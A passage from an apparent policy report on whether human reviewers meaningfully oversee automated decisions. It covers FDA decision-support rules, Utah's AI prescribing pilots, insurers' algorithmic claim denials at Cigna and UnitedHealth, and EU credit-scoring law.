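The general laws on automated decisions do little to hold individual reviewers accountable, but doctors are already accountable for their work. States license them, medical boards can discipline them, and patients can sue them for malpractice. American lawmakers have therefore tended to treat licensed clinicians as a safeguard they can rely on. Under federal law, whether the regulator has to check a piece of software can depend on whether the clinician is able to check it.

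### Software that a doctor can check for herself

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. Decision-support software advises a clinician about a patient, for example by suggesting an antibiotic that suits the patient's infection, allergies and kidney function. To escape regulation as a device, it must meet four criteria:

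1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the intention is not for her to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

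The independent-review criterion treats the doctor's judgment as a reason not to regulate the software. If she can see that the software recommended an antibiotic because of a particular guideline and laboratory result, she can notice that the result is a year old. Software that doesn't let her see the basis for its recommendation is a device, and the FDA's rules apply.

But the criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, and doctors may use it differently. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A company can supply all of this without observing doctors use the product. The statute doesn't require anyone to measure how often doctors read the explanation or catch a bad recommendation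 once the software is in use. If they mostly click "accept", as experienced radiologists have done with wrong AI suggestions in experiments, the FDA has not examined the software or the doctors' review, which was supposed to make an FDA examination unnecessary.

The January 2026 guidance keeps the same statutory framework, according to the law firm commentary *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, in one change, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if that recommendation is clinically appropriate. This is easy to defend where only one treatment is right, since adding bad options would help nobody,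 but it changes the doctor's task. Choosing among three antibiotics resembles what Chiodo and colleagues call endpoint action, while accepting or rejecting a single one is closer to trivial monitoring.

The guidance also drops most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically counted as a device, according to the National Law Review. The FDA now considers urgency, along with the level of automation, when it assesses whether a clinician can independently review the recommendation. Urgency seems to belong in that assessment, because a doctor can't use an explanation without time to read it.

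Another federal change could make review harder. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary on clinical AI, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs from 28 December 2026. If a hospital doesn't have that information, its doctors can hardly review the basis of a sepsis warning.

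### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets some AI systems prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company, and with the agency that regulates the company's field, to suspend certain state rules for a limited period. In October 2026 it approved a system from Nolla Health that writes initial acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and clinical data. It offers no oral drugs and does not treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the doctor's part shrinks during the pilot:

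1. For up to 100 patients, a licensed physician reviews and approves each prescription before it goes to the patient.
2. For 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily, after the fact.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

The doctor is in the loop only while she approves prescriptions in advance. Once the system issues them itself, she isn't on the loop either, because she can't stop a prescription that has already gone out. Her judgment may still help a patient whose treatment needs correcting, but it now serves mainly to assess the system. If she reviews only a weekly sample, most patients may get no human judgment.

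This staging assumes that a doctor's agreement shows the system is right, and that enough agreement about early patients makes it safe to check later ones less closely. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real-world cases. That figure could reflect good recommendations, reviewers who tend to accept what they see, or both. Nolla's chief medical advisor also belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, so the reviewers are not wholly independent of the company.

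The patient numbers are also small. If the doctor finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would produce 100 clean cases in a row about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). With 1,000 clean cases, the equivalent rate is about 0.3 per cent. Either rate may be tolerable for acne creams, but another Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew 192 drugs and supplements, including blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

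Doctronic's plan is longer than Nolla's. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review prescriptions before renewal for the first 250 patients and after renewal for the next 1,000. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists rates to measure, such as how often doctors and the AI agree, but doesn't set a figure the AI must reach.

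Utah has set minimum agreement rates for a third company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. A system that doctors would agree with 97 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage by luck. ASCO AI in Oncology's account of the Nolla pilot includes no minimum rate, and the company's 96 per cent would not meet Legion's. The comparison is rough, since choosing a first acne treatment probably leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an existing drug.

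A high pass mark can also reward deference. Suppose that each doctor, judging alone, departs from the consensus of colleagues on 5 per cent of renewals, independently of the others. Two doctors would then disagree on about 9.5 per cent of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If a system always matched the consensus, a doctor would still disagree with it on 5 per cent of cases, so it would fail Legion's test unless its reviewers deferred to it. If doctors do differ this much about renewals, 99 per cent agreement is evidence of rubber-stamping.

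Utah has a partial remedy. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and the measured rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other. Readers could then compare the two rates to see whether reviewers agree with the AI suspiciously often. The office also expects companies to publish the dates they moved to each new phase and the results that triggered each move.

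### What would stop the loosening

The Doctronic agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. None of these terms sets an error rate that would halt the pilot automatically.

The state has nevertheless moved slowly. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between its AI and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The page gave no agreement rate. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November.

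Opposition from doctors may be part of the reason. In April, 11 of the state medical board's 14 members signed a letter objecting to the pilot, and the board recommended suspending it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued similarly in May that a routine renewal could miss overdue laboratory tests. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the AI would have to perform safely and consistently before the next phase.

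The two sides disagree partly about what doctors do now. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient, or by asking a standard set of questions. If so, the AI might replace very little judgment, and its questions about side effects and other drugs could be more thorough than those many patients get today. The board, by contrast, describes what a renewal ought to involve. A study of renewals done without AI would help settle which description is closer to the truth.

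The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which supports the pilot, explains that most pharmacy laws are also an obstacle because they assume a physician personally approves every renewal. Utah deals with this partly through an agreement that its licensing division will not discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor's name on the prescription therefore does not necessarily mean that she assessed it, or that her licence is at stake. Doctronic remains responsible for the pilot, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

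### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

The same office has drafted a much stricter definition of review. It posted the text on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session, so it is not yet law or even a numbered bill. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

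- spot checks on some of the outputs;
- checks made once the patient already has the result;
- checks on nothing more than whether the software worked or the paperwork is filled in;
- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- review by a clinician whose caseload, schedule or access to information doesn't allow her to judge each case properly.

By this definition, the daily and weekly checks in Nolla's pilot are not meaningful review. The draft would still allow them, but only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla already has. The definition also excludes on-the-loop supervision, even by an attentive doctor. It excludes overloaded reviewers too, which addresses a problem that the EU's AI Act leaves to the deployer, but it sets no maximum number of cases or minimum time for each.

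The draft would also link liability to review. If a clinician acted on a wrong output, a court would presume she had met the standard of care, provided that nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. If a system acted before any clinician reviewed its output, whoever controlled the system, which could include its developer, would be liable as a health care provider.

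Juries would have to decide what a reasonable provider would have noticed, and how a doctor reviews a scan seems to matter to them. In a study in *Nature Health* that Nonalgorithmic cites, about 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure was 53 per cent for a radiologist who had also read it beforehand, and so had her own view to compare with the AI's.

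### Reserved tasks and the right to override

Other states have tried to keep AI out of some tasks. Tanner reports that state legislatures considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. An AI system therefore may not make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, but it may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. According to Khan, Rhode Island's S 2197, enacted in 2026, lets AI support mental healthcare but not replace therapeutic functions. The Illinois nursing bill, SB 3702, had not been enacted when Khan wrote in August. Besides assessments and care plans, it would reserve triage and decisions to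 admit, discharge or transfer a patient.

Therapy is a plausible case where the human adds moral standing, because a client may reasonably want another person to understand her, however accurate a chatbot is. But Illinois requires a licence, which suggests that its legislators also cared about skill. Its rule on treatment plans has the usual problem that a therapist can approve a machine's plan without thinking about it. Triage looks more like a prediction of who needs help soonest. If a machine predicted this better than nurses, a supporter of the nursing bill would need a reason other than patient safety.

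The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in 2025, is also still a bill in Khan's account. It would leave AI in place but protect clinicians who override a decision-support system when, in their professional judgment, doing so is in the patient's best interest. Like the other worker-in-command bills, it protects a veto, which can't help a patient if the clinician doesn't notice that the software is wrong.

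A clinician with this right might still hesitate to use it. In an experiment at Brown University, also cited by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults considered a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The latter figure fell to 48.8 per cent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who wrongly overrides an AI may therefore fare better in court if the jury knows how often the AI is wrong.

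### Diagnosis with no clinician reading the result

Under US device law, software that analyses medical images can't use the decision-support exclusion, but the FDA can authorise it to make a diagnosis that no clinician checks. In April 2018 the agency authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

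The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, had set targets in advance. The system had to detect more than 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. It detected 87.2 per cent and cleared 90.7 per cent. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training.

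The system therefore misses about one in eight patients who have the disease, and no clinician looks at the photographs of those it clears. The FDA accepted that risk knowing roughly how large it was. It has no comparable figure for doctors who review advice from exempt decision-support software, and relies instead on their licence and their ability to see the basis of the advice. The authorisation is also hard to reconcile with the view that only a person has the moral standing to diagnose, although a specialist still examines the patients whom the system refers when it finds disease.

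Regulators must still decide what level of measured performance is good enough. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's report whether an algorithm that detects sepsis should be 95, 80 or 70 per cent accurate. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. A trial's average result also may not hold for patients unlike those in the trial.

Some campaigners want to extend the approach from single diagnoses to medical practice generally. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill under which states would license companies to provide care through AI, sometimes with no human supervising individual cases. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". It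 would first hold a two-year provisional licence, which would be issued automatically if the state made no decision within 90 days. Unlike the maker of IDx-DR, the company could start treating patients before it had met the standard. Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

Utah's pilots may also have to satisfy the FDA. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The question is serious because the system uses images of patients' faces.

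### A licence as proof of competence

| Rule | Status | Contribution assumed | Competence required | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support exclusion | In force | Judgment | Being a health care professional | None of the clinician's review |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | Temporary agreements | Judgment about each patient, later about the system | A physician's licence | Agreement rates, which mainly assess the AI |
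| Utah's draft definition | Draft for 2027 | Judgment and accountability | A provider's licence | None in advance; a jury may decide after harm |
| Illinois and Rhode Island therapy laws | Illinois in force; Rhode Island enacted | Judgment, perhaps moral standing | A professional licence in Illinois | None |
| Illinois nursing bill | Not law as of August 2026 | Judgment, perhaps moral standing | A nursing licence | None |
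| Right to Override Act | Not law as of August 2026 | A veto, guided by judgment | Being a health care worker | None |
| IDx-DR | Authorised in 2018 | None in reading the image | Training in taking photographs | A trial of the device |

Most of these rules accept a licence as sufficient, though it certifies knowledge of the subject rather than the ability to oversee AI. Slides from the State of Utah list the lack of a framework for "competency, scope, or oversight" as one of the gaps in regulation. Another of the state's pilots will test the level of licence needed by assessing whether dental hygienists who use an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

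## Medicine: physicians who review insurers' refusals of care

American law also relies on a doctor's medical licence when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Insurers cover only care that is "medically necessary", and in many states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. This doctor, often called a medical director, works for the insurer and normally never meets the patient. Some reviews happen before treatment, which is called prior authorisation, and others afterwards, when the bill arrives.

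### One blood test

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test because his own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, traced what happened to the $350 claim:

1. The test confirmed the deficiency, and the claim went to Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan.
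2. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked the test against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it, and flagged a mismatch.
3. A medical director signed the refusal. Former employees said that doctors signed these in batches, without seeing patients' records.
4. Cigna sent van Terheyden a letter with her signature, stating that the test was not medically necessary.
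5. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency.
6. He asked for an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor from outside Cigna found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

A requirement for physician review applies at the third step. Doctors also took part in the fifth and sixth steps, but only because van Terheyden kept objecting. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records in a letter, but faulted him for lacking a diagnosis that only a test could have provided. A reviewer can evidently consult the file and still add little judgment.

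### What 1.2 seconds leaves room for

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica reviewed. That comes to about 100 hours in total. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. With that average, the doctors could have given ten minutes to at most one claim in 500, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

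Real review would have been expensive. At five minutes a claim, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so Cigna had previously paid them. A mandate for real review can therefore help patients, because an insurer may pay a small claim to avoid the cost of refusing it properly. PxDx removed that incentive. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

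Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. It also disputed that its doctors refuse claims without examining them. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Patients had filed that lawsuit in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd found that, under the plans' plain language, an algorithm could not make the decision even if "a medical director pushes the button".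 California law also lets only a licensed professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone decide themselves.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the patients' allegations were true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx itself. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that these patients had none. They had no evidence to the contrary, and patients can hardly challenge PxDx if they can't find out whether Cigna used it on their claims.

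As of August 2026, the parties were still gathering evidence, and no court had ruled on what Cigna's doctors did. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

### Who may refuse, and after reading what

When the patients sued, California already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse care on medical grounds. SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, added rules for software. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 1120* (2024). Texas and Washington later passed similar laws. Federal rules cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance to many older and disabled Americans.

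| Rule | Who may refuse | What the person must consider | Must the specialty match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history "as applicable", and individual circumstances | No |
| Texas, SB 815 and the existing code | An "appropriate" physician, dentist or other provider | No list, but special circumstances of the case count | Not for the refusal itself |
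| Washington, SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional acting within their scope of practice | The same three things as in California | No, but the insurer must disclose the reviewer's specialty |
| Medicare Advantage, 42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566 | A physician or other professional with expertise appropriate to the service | The patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes | Appropriate expertise, not an exact match |

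California's law fits the Cigna case well. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment, and applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna would gain little by arguing that PxDx isn't AI. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which Khan's survey lists as a House bill, took effect on 11 June 2026, except for two sections that start in January 2027. Its wording on the reviewer's task is close to California's, but it governs prior authorisation, so it probably wouldn't cover a refusal like van Terheyden's, which was made after the test. The law defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which may not include a fixed list of procedures and diagnoses. However, a separate sentence covers simpler software, because it bars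 insurers from using "algorithms" to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review.

Texas appears to have the strictest law. Passed in 2025, it applies to plans issued or renewed from January 2026 and bars a reviewing company from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a refusal. Khan describes this as an outright prohibition. But the law permits automated "administrative support", and a company could argue that this includes flagging a claim for a doctor.

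An earlier committee version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), left less room for that argument because of two provisions that were later dropped. One would have barred automated systems from suggesting or assisting with a refusal. The other would have allowed only a physician in the same or a similar specialty to refuse care that a physician had ordered.

The Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code* requires that, before a refusal, the treating physician have a chance to discuss the treatment plan with a doctor in the same or a similar specialty. The patient's provider can also request a specialist review on appeal. The same chapter restricts pay and performance standards based on the volume of refusals, an incentive that the other two states' provisions on refusals do not address. The chapter does not apply to reviews for Medicare or Medicaid patients, or to the terms and benefits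 of employee plans under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits.

ERISA often overrides state law, but Judge Drozd held that it does not override California's physician rule, because the rule regulates insurance. He reasoned in part that the rule changes the bargain between insurers and patients, since Californians can no longer get a lower premium in return for letting a machine refuse care on medical grounds.

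### UnitedHealth's predictions

UnitedHealth is being sued over a different kind of tool, nH Predict, which uses data about earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar setting after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that the company relied on these predictions instead of doctors' judgment to cut off coverage for Medicare Advantage patients. They also allege that managers pressed employees to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

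In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. He dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. As in the Cigna case, the contract claim depends on plan documents that promised decisions by clinical staff or physicians, and the ruling did not settle whether the company kept that promise.

If the allegations are true, a signature at either company did not show that the reviewer had made an independent decision. Cigna's doctors had no time to form a view, while a reviewer at UnitedHealth could have read the whole file and still had little freedom to depart from the prediction. The federal rules would forbid a refusal based on the prediction alone, because the plan must consider the patient's own history, but a reviewer can cite that history in a letter whose conclusion was fixed in advance.

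### Records that could expose a rubber stamp

A doctor signed off on every PxDx refusal, so an inspector who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. The problem was visible in Cigna's own spreadsheets. The company sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

Such time records can show that a doctor didn't read a medical file, since nobody can read one in 1.2 seconds. They are weak evidence that a doctor considered it properly, because a doctor can leave a file open for ten minutes without thinking about it. The provisions on refusals in California, Texas and Washington set no minimum review time and don't require insurers to log how long the doctor spent. The time limits they do set are maximums. California allows five business days for an ordinary decision before treatment, and Washington allows three calendar days for an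 ordinary electronic request. Patients need those deadlines, but the cheapest way for an insurer to meet them is to review faster.

Refusal rates have a different weakness, because they combine the software's work with the doctor's. Utah's SB 319 will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics from January 2027, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. A federal rule from 2024 likewise makes Medicare Advantage insurers publish the shares of prior authorisation requests they approve, refuse, and approve after appeal, and the average time to a decision. That average covers the whole wait, so it wouldn't show if a doctor took one second to sign a refusal that arrived after two days.

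A more useful figure would be the rate at which doctors reject the software's flags. If PxDx were right about 99 per cent of the claims it flagged, a careful doctor with 60,000 flagged claims, about the number that van Terheyden's reviewer refused in one month, should have released around 600. If she released none, she was probably not reviewing the claims. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires insurers to report this rate.

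Regulators could ask for records of physicians' reviews in an audit. The Texas commissioner may inspect a company's use of automated systems "at any time", a power broad enough to cover logs of batch approvals. California's regulator must examine compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of health plans and can impose penalties. Washington's law lets the commissioner audit insurers' "policies and procedures" for using AI. Those documents could describe a review process that nobody follows, so how useful an audit is depends on whether the commissioner also asks for records of actual decisions.

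### Why a high reversal rate proves little

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals, and presents this as the tool's error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals. Those reversals don't show how many of the roughly 99,800 refusals that patients didn't appeal were wrong.

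More appeals would help less than one might expect. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, 1,000 refusals would produce 50 appeals and 40 known errors. The true error rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all the refusals that weren't appealed were correct, to 99 per cent, if they were all wrong.

The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to try, which would make the reversal rate overstate the errors among all refusals. But appealing can be hard, and van Terheyden needed two rounds even though he was a physician. Other patients give up because they are too ill or because $350 isn't worth months of letters, and the insurer may have been just as wrong to refuse them.

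Even a correct reversal doesn't show that the first doctor failed to review the case. The patient may have supplied new records, or the doctor may have read the file carefully and applied a policy that was too strict. A failed appeal also doesn't show that the refusal was right, as van Terheyden's first appeal illustrates.

A regulator could avoid the selection problem by drawing refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and having outside doctors decide the cases afresh. With 400 files and an error rate of about 10 per cent, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. This would measure wrongful refusals well, but the regulator would still need time records or planted errors to establish whether the insurer's doctor had done any of the work.

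### The oath and the licence

Supporters of these laws expect the doctor to contribute more than accuracy. Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argued in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should refuse care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm". In a statement from Senator Becker's office promoting the California bill, the president of the state medical association praised a physician's "expertise and compassion". Orwall's argument appeals to doctors' moral standing, and perhaps to their accountability, although Cigna's medical directors were also doctors.

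These laws mainly assume that the reviewer adds judgment. California and Washington list what the reviewer must consider, and Washington lets algorithms approve requests without a doctor. If the reason for requiring a doctor were that only a person has the standing to decide about a patient's care, approvals would need a person too. Requiring a doctor only for refusals could reflect a belief that a person's conscience is needed only when someone would be left without care, but it is easier to explain as protection against wrongful refusals.

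The laws make reviewers only partly accountable. In California, a written refusal sent to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. In Washington, the notice must give the credentials of whoever had "clinical oversight" of the decision, and that could be a supervisor who never opened the file. California's administrative penalties fall on the health plan, so they give the signing doctor no personal reason to read more carefully.

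California requires the reviewer to be competent in the clinical issues, and Medicare Advantage requires relevant expertise, but neither requires the reviewer to know how the insurer's software tends to go wrong. Insurers in California and Washington must periodically review the performance of their AI tools, but they don't have to measure how many of the tools' wrongful refusals their doctors catch.

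## Credit: lenders and the right to a human review

Laws on insurers' refusals name the kind of professional who must decide, but consumer credit laws mostly leave that choice to the lender. Credit laws also differ over whether having a person decide makes the decision safer. European law gives borrowers a way to get a human review, while American bank regulators have long treated the loan officer as a possible source of error and discrimination.

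### From a score to a refusal

A credit score predicts whether an applicant will repay by comparing her with past borrowers. It becomes a decision only when the bank's managers set a cut-off, for example 200 points, and the bank refuses applicants who score below it. The managers choose the cut-off by weighing expected losses against how much they want to lend. Every refusal therefore involves some human judgment, but that judgment is about the whole pool of applicants rather than the person refused.

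A person can take part in an individual credit decision at several points. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the agency that supervises national banks in the United States, allowed a bank to decide by score alone or to combine the score with human judgment. It also described banks that use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. With a band from 190 to 210, the software decides the cases outside the band and sends those within it to an analyst. Some banks also let officers override the score by approving someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it. The newer laws place human review later, after the bank has refused credit and the borrower has complained.

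A mistake in lending is harder to identify than a mistake in diagnosis. In an example from the OCC's guidance, borrowers who score 200 have 60 good accounts for every bad one. If a bank sets its cut-off just above that score, about 98% of the applicants it rejects at 200 would have repaid. The policy may still be sensible, because one bad loan can cost as much as many good ones earn. A reviewer who reopens a file can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, but she can find that the file contains somebody else's debt or that the applicant has savings that were missing from the model's data.

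### SCHUFA and the officer who follows the score

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from the agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency described its methods in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

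According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, no one disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The question was whether a score is a decision at all. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

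Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a calculation it had not made, and the agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision. The ruling also means that if a loan officer signs refusals because the scores are low, the bank can't defend them as human decisions, since the automated decision took place before she saw the file.

The Court set no threshold for "strongly". It relied on the German court's account, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. But officers who read every file may refuse low scorers almost as often as officers who sign without looking. To tell them apart, a court would need the kind of evidence the Amsterdam court wanted from Uber about how decisions were made. Under this test, the agency's legal position also depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may not be able to observe.

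The *SCHUFA* ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

A later case dealt with how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's credit standing, had automatically rated hers as too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", but what it had to disclose remained in dispute. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

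According to Data Protection Hub's case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it used but need not hand over the algorithm. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if her income had been €200 higher. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine them in private and decide what she may see.

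A reviewer needs this explanation as much as the customer does. An officer who knows that a debt of €900 changed the outcome can check whether the debt is real, which would be impossible from a score of 187 alone. Yet neither judgment requires a lender to give its own reviewer the information that the borrower must receive.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This newer rule avoids the argument over what counts as a "solely" automated decision. A bank can't remove the borrower's right to a human review by adding an officer, however careful that officer is. Muller, in slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes this as an extension of scope compared with the GDPR.

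The directive gives the borrower a right to human intervention, which has three parts. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give the lender her own point of view. She can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her after relying on automated processing, it must tell her that it did so and how she can contest the result.

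Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan of €6,000, and the explanation reveals that the model counted a car loan she has already repaid. She sends the final statement, and a reviewer corrects the record. The reviewer needs little skill because she has found the error and supplied the proof. But if all the data are right and she replies that she starts a better-paid job in March, the reviewer has to judge how much weight to give a signed contract. The directive gives her the same right in both cases, although only the second calls for much judgment.

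Two further provisions of Article 18 restrict the reviewer. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy. Once the agreement is made, the lender can't cancel it or change it to the borrower's detriment on the grounds that the assessment was carried out badly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. A cautious reviewer therefore has a reason to confirm a refusal, since the lender may lose only one customer if the refusal is mistaken but is bound by a mistaken approval for the life of the loan.

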